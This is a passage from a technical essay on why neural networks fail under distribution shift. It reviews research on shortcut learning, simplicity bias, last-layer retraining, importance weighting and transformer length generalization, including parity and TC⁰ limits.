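| Example | Old setting, before and after | New setting, before and after |
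|---|---|---|
| Straight line (misspecification) | 0.006, 0.34 | 17.3, 0.34 |
| Two features, a = 0.1 (underspecification) | 0, 0 | 3.24, 0 |
| Coloured digits (structural conflict) | 15%, 25% | 90%, 25% |

Only the two-feature learner improves in the new setting without getting worse in the old one. If error in the old setting rises, the cause could be either misspecification or structural conflict.

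Koh and colleagues report that their networks trained on mixed data did well in both settings, which fits underspecification best. But a network that can tell which setting an image comes from can learn a separate rule for each, and so do well in both even where the settings conflict. The choice of datasets also favours this result, because Koh and colleagues wanted shifts that cause a large drop in performance but that a learner could plausibly overcome. They did not expect a model to handle arbitrary shifts.

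Finding the better predictor is much harder without data from the new setting. On the land-use task, three specialized training methods, including invariant risk minimization, scored between 30.0 and 31.7 per cent in the worst region, while ordinary training scored 32.3 per cent.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) tests nine methods the same way on six datasets whose inputs combine several kinds of data. It also cites a finding from the NICO++ image benchmark that earlier datasets cover only a narrow range of shifts, so the WILDS comparisons may not be typical.

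### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier's last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. If those features are the right ones, retraining only the last layer should be enough to repair the network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this on several datasets with known shortcuts.

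One of these, Waterbirds, contains photographs of birds pasted onto landscapes. In 95 per cent of the training images, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land. A ResNet-50 trained on these images classified only 73.8 per cent correctly in its worst group, the combination of bird and background, out of four, on which it was least accurate. When the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. Even a network trained without any mismatched images improved from 38.4 to 94 per cent. Both networks could recognize the birds, but the background overrode that information in their predictions.

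Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the last layer, froze the rest of the network and fitted a new last layer to a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after.

| Dataset and shortcut | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9, then 92.9 | 98.1, then 94.2 |
| CelebA, hair colour: sex | 46.9, then 88.3 | 95.3, then 91.3 |
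| MultiNLI, logical relation between sentences: words such as "never" | 65.9, then 74.7 | 82.8, then 82.1 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments: groups mentioned | 55.6, then 70.1 | 92.1, then 87.2 |

Since the repaired networks have the same architecture as the originals, the class contained much better predictors for the worst groups. The averages help separate the other two explanations because they weight each group by its share of the training data and so estimate accuracy on the training distribution. On three of the datasets, the average fell by about four or five points, which suggests some structural conflict, because the shortcut helped in training. Part of the fall may come from fitting the new layer to few examples. On MultiNLI, the worst group gained 8.8 points while the average lost only 0.7, so that failure is closer to underspecification.

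These networks had all been pretrained on other images or text, which might explain their useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which served as the shortcut, and the bottom half showed a harder image of a digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it completely and had zero accuracy on the worst group of mismatched test images. A new last layer still recovered high accuracy for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks. When the top digit matched the label in only 99 per cent of training images, a new last layer recovered nearly all the achievable accuracy even for cars and trucks.

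The same architecture learns to classify cars and trucks when it trains on the bottom halves alone, so the failure with them does not show that the class was too small. The earlier layers of the network that failed had not learned the necessary features, perhaps because it could rely on the digit instead. So although a successful repair shows that the class contained a good predictor, an unsuccessful one does not settle whether it did.

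Something similar happens with ImageNet classifiers, which tend to judge objects by texture more than by shape. On images where the two conflict, a standard ResNet-50 went by shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, and training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4 per cent. Someone who retrained only the last layer would have badly underestimated how much predictors in the class could rely on shape.

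Later work has mostly supported the result on shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a follow-up in which Izmailov and others found that features from ordinary training were about as good as those from specialized methods. They also cite Lee and others, who showed that which layers to retrain depends on the type of shift. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes last-layer retraining as the state of the art for improving accuracy in the worst groups.

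### Reweighting the training data

Another test gives more weight to training examples whose inputs are more common in deployment than in training. If the relation between input and label stays the same and data are plentiful, the weights change the fit only if the class lacks the true function. Halbert White's check for misspecification uses the same principle. When the class does lack the true function, Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that the weighted fit approaches the best function in the class for deployment, which the ordinary fit generally misses.

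For example, suppose the straight-line learner trains on inputs between 0 and 1 but will be used only on inputs between 0.5 and 1. Its ordinary fit has an error of 1/180 on those inputs. If all the training weight is put on the upper half, it returns y = 1.5x − 13/24, which has an error of 1/2880, sixteen times smaller. A learner that can fit quadratics learns x² with or without the weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights often make no difference to a deep network, which might seem to suggest that its function class contains the truth. They weighted some label classes more heavily than others, by factors of up to 256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, the results for most ratios were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. *Understand the Effect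 of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of these experiments on a small scale, with the same result.

But if a network fits every training point, weighting the examples differently has no effect on it, whether or not its class contains the true function. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the losses on the individual examples, and if every loss is zero, the sum is zero for any choice of weights. Suppose the true function is y = |x − 1/2| and the learner fits polynomials of degree twenty to twenty points. No polynomial equals this function, so the class is misspecified, but many polynomials in the class pass through all twenty points, so their training loss is zero under any weighting.

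The usual loss for classifiers never quite reaches zero, but much the same happens once a network classifies every training example correctly. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) notes that Byrd and Lipton's result applies to data the model can separate in this way. It finds that for linear models on such data, the weights affect how fast training converges, which would explain why their effect is visible early in training.

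A penalty on large network weights restores some of the effect of the example weights, presumably because the network can no longer fit every example perfectly and has to trade some errors against others. Byrd and Lipton point out that the effect then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restores some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not. A test of the hypothesis class should not depend on such choices.

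Leaving examples out is more effective than weighting them, because it changes which points the network has to fit. Kirichenko and colleagues report a baseline that trains the whole network on a random subset with groups of equal size. The smallest of the four groups in Waterbirds has 56 images, so the subset can have at most 224 of the 4,795 training images. The baseline still reached 89.1 per cent accuracy in the worst group, compared with 74.9 per cent for ordinary training on all the images.

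### When accuracies fall on a line

Researchers can also compare many networks, instead of retraining one, by plotting each network's accuracy after a shift against its accuracy on ordinary held-out data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports strong correlations between the two on variants of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and on satellite and wildlife images from WILDS. The relation held across architectures, training set sizes and training durations. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for Camelyon17, the cancer dataset on which Teney and colleagues found a trade-off.

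A tight line is evidence against one form of underspecification, in which networks that are equally accurate in training differ widely in deployment, because those differences would scatter the points above and below the line. It is also evidence against a strong structural conflict, which should make the line slope downwards, at least among the most accurate networks. Misspecification could produce a tight line if the same function were missing from every architecture's class, but so could an inductive bias shared by all the networks, even if every class contained a much better predictor.

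Results on satellite images suggest that a shared bias is sometimes the better explanation. Miller and colleagues found a strong correlation on these images, yet Koh and colleagues raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3 to 48.6 per cent by adding data from the new setting. Unless accuracy in the old setting rose by a similar amount, the class contains predictors well above the line that ordinary training does not find.

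Whether a line appears also depends on which shifts the benchmark includes. On the coloured digits, a predictor that follows colour is right 85 per cent of the time in training, and one that follows shape is right 75 per cent of the time. If colour matches the label in 80 per cent of test images, the colour predictor is still better, so training accuracy appears to be a good guide to deployment. If colour matches the label in fewer than 75 per cent, the shape predictor is better, and a benchmark that included only the milder shift would miss this failure.

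Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make accuracy before and after a shift negatively correlated. They prove a lower bound on the error after a shift for linear classifiers. Miller and colleagues' theory of why lines appear assumes that the data are Gaussian, as *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes. It is therefore risky to expect a line on a new dataset because one appeared on ImageNet.

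### Keeping several hypotheses during deployment

Test-time adaptation changes a trained network during deployment, using the new inputs but no labels. Many methods adjust the network to lower the entropy of its predictions, which makes it more confident. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this objective is underspecified. With two possible labels, a prediction made with 90 per cent confidence has the same entropy whether the label it favours is right or wrong.

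The existing method DeYO reached almost the same final entropy (0.241 to 0.249) in five runs with different seeds on images with a simulated zoom blur, but its accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent. Zoom blur is an unfavourable example, because DeYO's results varied much less on most other corruptions.

The proposed remedy keeps several hypotheses instead of one. It makes three copies of the network's normalization layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, and the copies share all the other weights. Each copy adapts to the incoming images by lowering the entropy of its predictions. A penalty discourages the copies from responding in the same way to small changes in the input. The system then combines their predictions.

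In one experiment, Shamsi and colleagues mixed together images that had 15 kinds of severe corruption. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and a ResNet-50. SAR is another method that adapts a single copy.

| Method | Vision transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.9 | 30.6 |
| SAR | 57.8 | 38.1 |
| DeYO | 57.1 | 31.4 |
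| Three copies, no penalty | 60.6 | 33.1 |
| Three copies, with penalty | 61.4 | 34.4 |

Keeping three copies improves on DeYO by 4.3 points for the vision transformer and 3.0 for the ResNet-50. Most of the transformer's gain comes from simply having three copies, but on the ResNet-50, SAR does better with one copy. When images arrived one at a time and each run used only one kind of corruption, the three copies with the penalty raised the transformer's average from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent. Prediction takes about three times as long as with one copy, and the researchers found little benefit from using more than three.

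Adaptation itself produced a much larger gain, which is more informative about the hypothesis class. Changing only the normalization layers roughly doubled the transformer's accuracy on the mixed corruptions, so the class contained a far better predictor close to the one training returned. The comparison does not show whether the adapted network still does well on ordinary images. If it doesn't, the settings may conflict, as they do for the straight line.

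### Environments that nobody can sample

All these methods need data from the new setting, or at least knowledge of how it differs. Retraining requires labelled examples, weighting requires an estimate of which inputs will be common, and even test-time adaptation requires a stream of new inputs. An agent in an open-ended environment may meet situations that its developers could not sample, including some that arise only because of its own actions.

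A class that passes every available test may still be too small for such an environment. On any stretch of length 1, some straight line fits x² with an error of 1/180. But the lowest error on a stretch of length L is L⁴/180, so the best line on a stretch of length 10 has an error of about 56. A developer who retrained the line for each short stretch would never notice the problem. The agent theorists' argument for misspecification is about the whole range of situations an agent might face, so data from a few more hospitals or countries can't refute it.

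## Why training prefers some features

When several features fit the training data, inductive bias determines which of them a network uses. In networks trained from scratch, this bias favours features that are simple or large in scale, sometimes over features that predict the label better.

### Stars and moons

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of deep networks under the term "shortcut learning". In its simplest example, a three-layer network is trained to tell stars from moons in pictures. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with this layout, but its accuracy falls to chance when position no longer indicates the label.

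At least three rules fit the training pictures. One uses shape, one uses position, and one counts white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. The network learned the position rule, and nothing in its training data could have shown that people wanted the shape rule. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have taken this shortcut.

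They call any rule a shortcut if it passes ordinary held-out tests but fails elsewhere, which covers both underspecification and structural conflict. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) uses a narrower definition that requires a spurious feature to carry information about the label in training that the intended feature lacks. This definition covers structural conflict, as with the coloured digits, but excludes the stars and moons, whose shape already determines the label. A network's use of a shortcut is harder to explain when the shortcut adds no information.

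### The widest margin

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and every training input is y·(B, 1), where B is positive. The first coordinate is a shortcut and the second is the intended feature. A linear classifier predicts the label from the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so it can classify every training example correctly using either coordinate alone.

Developers usually train classifiers with the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is y times the score. This loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so gradient descent enlarges the weights for as long as it runs. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that if some linear classifier gets every training example right, the direction of the weights nevertheless converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest sum of squared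 weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1.

Here every example has the same margin, Bw₁ + w₂. The smallest weights that make it equal to 1 point in the same direction as (B, 1), so

w = (B, 1)/(B² + 1)

If the shortcut changes sign in deployment, the inputs become y·(−B, 1) and the score becomes y·(1 − B²)/(B² + 1). For B = 2, the weights are (0.4, 0.2) and the score is −0.6y, so every prediction is wrong. The weights (0, 1) would have been right in both settings, but their squares sum to 1 instead of 0.2. For B = 1/2, the weights are (0.4, 0.8) and the score is 0.6y, so every prediction is right. Both features predict the label perfectly in training for either value of B. Only the scale of the shortcut differs, so a developer could change the outcome by measuring the shortcut in different units.

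With squared error, the two-feature learner introduced at the beginning ended at a different predictor for each set of starting weights. Logistic loss eventually removes that variation. Suppose B = 2 and the starting weights are (0, 3), so the classifier initially uses only the intended feature. Each step adds a multiple of (2, 1) to the weights. Once the training margin has grown from 3 to 8, the classifier gets every reversed input wrong. With a step size of 0.1, this takes about 5,900 steps, by which point the loss is only about 0.0003. Soudry and colleagues show that such convergence is generally very slow. Different seeds might therefore behave differently if a developer stops training early, but they would all fail on reversed inputs after much longer training.

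*Position* (2026) notes that other researchers have extended the result to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor.

### Shortcuts with exceptions

The derivation assumes that the shortcut never fails in training. A single example where it does fail, of the form y·(−B, 1), adds the requirement that −Bw₁ + w₂ be at least 1. The smallest weights that meet both requirements are (0, 1), which ignore the shortcut. Yet networks rely on image backgrounds even when the training images include exceptions and the object's shape determines the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) give two explanations in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

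One reason training can prefer a shortcut to shape is that shape involves many pixels. As the number of training images grows, a linear classifier needs larger weights to separate them all by shape. It needs smaller weights if it uses the shortcut for most images and shape only for the few exceptions, where the shortcut points to the wrong class. Let r be the length of the weight vector needed to classify the exceptions by shape, divided by the length needed for all the images. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that its weight in the maximum-margin classifier is between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. For r = 1/25, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers the margin of an ordinary example by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. As r approaches 1, the upper limit falls to zero and the classifier stops using the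 shortcut.

The other explanation is that training stops too soon. In the two-coordinate setup with B = 1, suppose the shortcut matches the label in a share p of the examples. With the exponential loss e^(−m), which is close to the logistic loss when margins are large, gradient descent from zero in very small steps has an exact solution. After training time t (the number of steps times their size), the margin is ln(1 + 2pt) where the shortcut matches the label and ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t) where it does not. The weight on the intended feature is half the sum of the two margins, and the weight on the shortcut is half their difference.

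For p = 0.9, the shortcut's weight rises to about 1.1 and stays there. Its share of the decision shrinks only because the other weight keeps growing, though slowly. The ratio of the two weights is 0.17 at t = 1,000 and still 0.08 at t = 1,000,000. At t = 1,000, the classifier still classifies correctly when a shortcut of the usual size is reversed, but it would fail if the reversed shortcut were six times as strong as in training. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that such ratios shrink in proportion to 1/ln t, and more slowly when the shortcut is more reliable.

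They also isolated this effect in deep networks. They made two copies of each training image, one with a shortcut that matched the label and one with a mismatched shortcut. They then duplicated the matched copies until they outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the shortcut. This happened with both handwritten digits and small photographs.

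*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes an effect in the opposite direction. Once a network fits most examples confidently through the shortcut, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the exceptions contribute relatively more. In the calculation above, the majority pushes the weights nine times as hard as the exceptions at the start, but less than 1 per cent harder by t = 1,000. In that linear case, the balance only stops the shortcut's weight from growing. The paper argues that in capable networks the exceptions can then overcome the preference for the shortcut.

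### The loss function as a cause

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) attributes shortcut learning to the logistic loss itself. In its experiment, each input has 300 coordinates: a shortcut multiplied by 10, an intended feature that always equals the label, and 298 coordinates of random noise. The shortcut matches the label in 90 per cent of the 1,000 training examples and in 10 per cent of the test examples.

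A trained linear classifier got every training example right but fewer than 40 per cent of the test examples, which is worse than guessing. It used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorized the noise in the exceptions to fit them. Puli and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, such as when the shortcut's scale is large enough, using the shortcut and memorizing the exceptions requires smaller weights than relying mainly on the intended feature. The classifier had fewer weights than examples, so excess weights do not explain the result.

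Unlike in the stars and moons example, an ordinary held-out test would have revealed the problem here. The classifier was right on about 90 per cent of new examples where the shortcut held and about 30 per cent of the exceptions, so its accuracy on new data from the training distribution would have been about 84 per cent. The intended feature alone would have given 100 per cent. Much of the failure is therefore estimation error. With far more examples and the same 298 noise coordinates, the classifier could no longer fit the exceptions by memorizing them.

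Puli and colleagues' remedy is to penalize margins that are too large, which pushes examples towards the same margin. When there are fewer weights than examples, only the intended feature can give every example exactly the same margin. One of their four losses adds a multiple of the squared score to the logistic loss. They tested the losses on three datasets with known shortcuts. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, in per cent, with ranges covering the four losses.

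| Loss, and how the researchers tuned training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, tuned on the worst group | 72.8 | 70.8 | 60.1 |
| Margin-controlling, tuned on the worst group | 79.4–82.8 | 75.9–80.5 | 67.8–69.9 |
| Logistic, tuned without group labels | 57.5 | 69.1 | 60.7 |
| Margin-controlling, tuned without group labels | 70.3–76.7 | 74.5–78.7 | 65.6–67.8 |

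Each figure is an average over only two seeds, but all four losses beat the logistic loss on every dataset. However, the remedy depends on exceptions in the training data. If every input is y·(B, 1), any classifier gives all the examples the same margin, so the penalty cannot favour the intended feature. Gradient descent from zero would still produce weights in the direction of (B, 1).

### Simple features crowd out complex ones

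The two features in these linear examples are equally simple. When features differ in simplicity, trained networks tend to rely on the simplest ones that fit, which is called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. One of their datasets has 50 features, each of which determines the label on its own. For the simplest feature, positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below, so the boundary needs only one piece. For each of the other 49, the two classes alternate over five separate intervals, so the boundary needs four.

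Shah and colleagues tested which features a network used by shuffling a feature's values among the test examples, which removed its relation to the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the networks ranked positive examples above negative ones no better than chance. When they shuffled all 49 complex features at once, the ranking remained perfect and the scores hardly changed. Even with 249 complex features, the networks used only the simple one. When they removed the simple feature from the training data, the same architectures reached 100 per cent accuracy with the complex ones.

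Image classifiers behaved the same way on pictures that paired a digit with a car or truck, like those in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment. Four standard architectures relied on the digit alone, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained without the digit.

In another dataset, the simple feature could predict at most 95 per cent of the labels, while each complex feature could predict them all. Small networks still relied on the simple feature and classified between 94.0 and 94.9 per cent of the held-out examples correctly. Without the simple feature they reached 100 per cent, so including it made them worse even on the training distribution. The networks that had the simple feature were therefore outside the near-optimal set, and their failure is not underspecification in the strict sense.

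The networks learned a boundary that used only the simplest of the 50 features, even though one that used all 50 would lie much further from the examples. The maximum-margin result therefore does not explain this preference. Puli and colleagues point out that a preference for linear features over nonlinear ones cannot explain why training favours one linear feature over another. At least two mechanisms seem to produce these preferences.

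Another difficulty is that "feature" has no general definition. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data for this reason, and offer a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) summarizes their finding as a tendency to depend on only a low-dimensional projection of the input, meaning a few weighted sums of its coordinates.

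### Availability and predictivity

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated data from two features, controlled how well each predicted the label, and multiplied the shortcut feature by a chosen factor to make it more available. They then measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier would.

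When both features were right 90 per cent of the time, networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. If its scale was large enough, they relied more on it even when it was right less often. When the shortcut had 64 times the scale of the intended feature and was right 85 per cent of the time, the excess reliance on it grew with the number of layers.

Linear models showed little of this bias. This is consistent with the derivation using y·(B, 1), because the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlap. No classifier gets every example right, so the logistic loss has a minimum at finite weights, and doubling a feature's scale just halves its best weight. The loss in the derivation has no such minimum, so the size of the weights determines which classifier training finds.

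Hermann and colleagues derive an approximate rule that very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class average from the boundary, in standard deviations. Under this rule, a feature that is right 85 per cent of the time outweighs one that is right 90 per cent of the time once its scale is about 1.24 times as large. The rule predicts which feature the network prefers but gives little indication of how strong the preference is.

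In images, a feature's area acts as its scale. When a ResNet-18 classified pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, it relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label more reliably. In the Waterbirds photographs, networks classified birds on mismatched backgrounds more accurately after the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour.

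Availability and predictivity are harder to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found, using its own measure, that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the label increased. In images where texture determines the label, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks relied on a few broad, smooth patterns, although many fine ones predicted the label better. It attributes this to the features a network learns first, which reduce the gradients it needs to learn the others.

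In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain together how simplicity, reliability and the amount of data affect which features training prefers. They compare training with finding the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule and a list of corrections. For example, a shortcut might take 10 bits to describe and be wrong for 10 per cent of examples, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and is never wrong. The shortcut's corrections add about 0.47 bits per example, so it gives the shorter total description only up to about 2,100 examples.

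On this account, more data can rule out a shortcut only if the shortcut has exceptions. More data can also do harm, because it can make it worthwhile to learn a complicated cue that improves predictions only in training. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched features in the order this theory predicts.

### Shortcuts in language models

Language models learn shortcuts too. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by McCoy and others that BERT, when judging whether one sentence follows from another, relied partly on how many words the two share. Word overlap is a poor guide for a pair such as "the judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge".

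The paper also argues that training a model to predict the next word gives it the same gradients whether it learns that two things occur together or that one causes the other. If so, the training objective itself is underspecified. But text often reports what happened when somebody intervened, so the data may distinguish the two better than the paper claims.

### Do networks need this bias?

The main counterclaim is that networks generalize only because of simplicity bias, so removing it would replace one failure with another. The strongest evidence that simplicity bias explains generalization comes from *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), which studied functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. A network with randomly set weights was far more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one.

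They then trained networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. About 18 billion billion functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test strings. The researchers also weakened the simplicity bias in some networks by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. These networks still fitted the training strings perfectly, but they made many more mistakes on the test strings when the true function was simple. Both kinds of network did badly when the true function was very complex.

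Some bias is therefore indispensable, but changing it can still help. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the bias by learning new activation functions, the simple curves (such as ReLU) that each unit applies to its input. They repeatedly trained fresh networks and adjusted the curve to improve performance on data left out of training. For image classification, the curves learned by starting from ReLU closely resembled the widely used GeLU, and accuracy barely improved. When networks had to output the class of the same images as a number, the new curves clearly helped, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

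Across 16 sets of tabular data, the new curves also closed the gap between standard networks and decision trees. On data with shortcuts, different curves led networks to use different image features. This suggests that developers can change which features the bias favours without removing the bias, as long as they have data that show which features it should favour.

Puli and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their networks did better in the worst groups even with a penalty on large weights. Abandoning a shortcut necessarily lowers training accuracy only under structural conflict. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that leaving the bias alone can also harm groups whose examples are harder to learn, even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut.

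### Could a small class explain the same results?

In the linear examples, the model class contains the right predictor by construction. Shah and colleagues show that this is also true of their networks, which learned the complex features once the simple one was removed. A model class that is too small therefore cannot explain these failures. It also doesn't explain why Hermann and colleagues' deeper networks relied more on the shortcut, since misspecification should become less of a problem as networks grow.

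The stars and moons experiment is less conclusive, because accuracy would also have fallen to chance if the three-layer network were unable to recognize shapes in arbitrary positions. Retraining the network on stars and moons in all positions would show whether it can.

Teney and colleagues' results also fit both explanations, because changing the activation function changes both which functions a network of a given size can express and which of those it tends to learn. If the ReLU networks fitted the training data as closely as the networks with new activation functions did, their lower test accuracy would suggest that training selected worse functions from those they could express. If they could not fit the data even after long training on many examples, they might have been unable to express a suitable function.

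## Why transformers fail on longer inputs

Length generalization is the ability of a network trained on short inputs to do the same task on longer ones. The correct rule is the same at every length. If the model class contains that rule, there is no structural conflict, and a failure means that training either selected the wrong function or did not fit the training data. For tasks such as addition, researchers can sometimes prove whether the class contains the rule, which nobody can do for recognizing a bird or a tumour.

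### What a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each symbol of the input into a vector (a list of numbers) and update these vectors in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an attention step gives every position a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, or only at earlier ones if the transformer has causal masking, as most language models do. Each weight is proportional to e^s, where the score s measures how well the vectors at the two positions match. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. All positions share the same learned parameters, so one trained transformer can process inputs of any length.

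An average ignores the order of its terms, so transformers usually add a position encoding to each symbol's vector to mark its position. Many transformers learn a separate encoding for each position. If no training input has more than 50 symbols, the encoding for position 51 never affects the training error, and gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. This is pure underspecification, but developers can prevent it without longer examples. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) packed several short examples into each training window and shifted them at random, so every encoding was trained. Their transformers still failed on some tasks, so untrained encodings cannot fully explain the failures.

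Attention also spreads out more as inputs grow. Suppose a transformer has to report the first symbol of its input, and gives the first position an attention score of 5 and all others 0. With 50 positions, the first gets about 75 per cent of the weight, but with 1,000 it gets only 13 per cent. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, found that transformers trained on this task could have trouble with longer strings. Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input length fixed the problem and improved length generalization in machine translation.

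### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence, however long the input. Zhou and colleagues point out that an ordinary computer can simulate one pass of a transformer in time proportional to the square of the input length. So if computing an answer requires time proportional to the cube of the input length, no single transformer can produce it in one pass for all lengths.

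William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, among others, proved a tighter limit, which *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) summarizes. With limited numerical precision, transformers compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. These are the functions that circuits of fixed depth can compute if their gates can take majority votes and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length.

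Permutation composition is the standard example of a task that probably lies outside TC⁰. The input is a list of shuffles of five objects, and the output is the order of the objects after all the shuffles. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this task is as hard as any in the class NC¹, which contains TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that NC¹ is strictly larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, every transformer fails on long enough lists, whatever its weights, and the failure is due to misspecification.

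But the argument doesn't establish a length at which failure has to begin. A transformer could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 shuffles. Even if each round took two layers, a 32-layer network would have enough layers for 65,536 shuffles. If such a network fails on 100 shuffles, the limit on circuits is unlikely to be the reason.

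### Parity

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. In 2020, Michael Hahn proved that a simplified transformer, in which each attention step looks at a single position, cannot compute parity for inputs of every length. He also studied more realistic transformers without layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each vector. He showed that the effect of changing one input symbol on their output shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length. Flipping any bit reverses the parity, so this seemed a serious limitation.

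Chiang and Cholak then wrote down the weights of a two-layer transformer that computes parity at every length. In the first layer, every position averages over the whole input to obtain k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the number of positions. Each position i compares this with i/n, and only position k is marked. In the second layer, one attention step gives more weight to odd positions and another gives more weight to even ones. The difference between their results is positive if k, the marked position, is odd. The network made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

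However, the network gives the correct answer a probability barely above 1/2. For even n, the output score is at most 2/n² in magnitude, so at n = 100 this probability is about 0.50005. Layer normalization can raise it arbitrarily close to 1, but only without the small constant that practical versions include for numerical stability.

The construction also needs position encodings that depend on the length of the whole input. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, avoid this and other unrealistic assumptions with a four-layer transformer that works with or without causal masking. They also prove that no one-layer transformer can compute parity for all input lengths. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For parity this equals the input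 length n, but for any one-layer transformer it grows only slightly faster than √n. A one-layer transformer is therefore misspecified for parity, and adding layers removes the misspecification.

But transformers do not learn these solutions in training. Chiang and Cholak report that transformers could not learn parity in practice. The transformers Zhou and colleagues trained did no better than chance on strings five or more symbols longer than the training strings.

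Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that if a transformer's output is sensitive to many input bits, even a tiny random change to its weights tends to produce a very different function on long inputs. Suppose a network computes parity on long inputs, with the two answers coded as +1 and −1. The mean squared difference between its outputs before and after such a change is at least about 1, which is also how much a network that always returned 0 would differ from the original. The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated points, which gradient descent is unlikely to hit. A network whose weights are very close to one of these points may do well on short strings, but it still fails on long enough ones.

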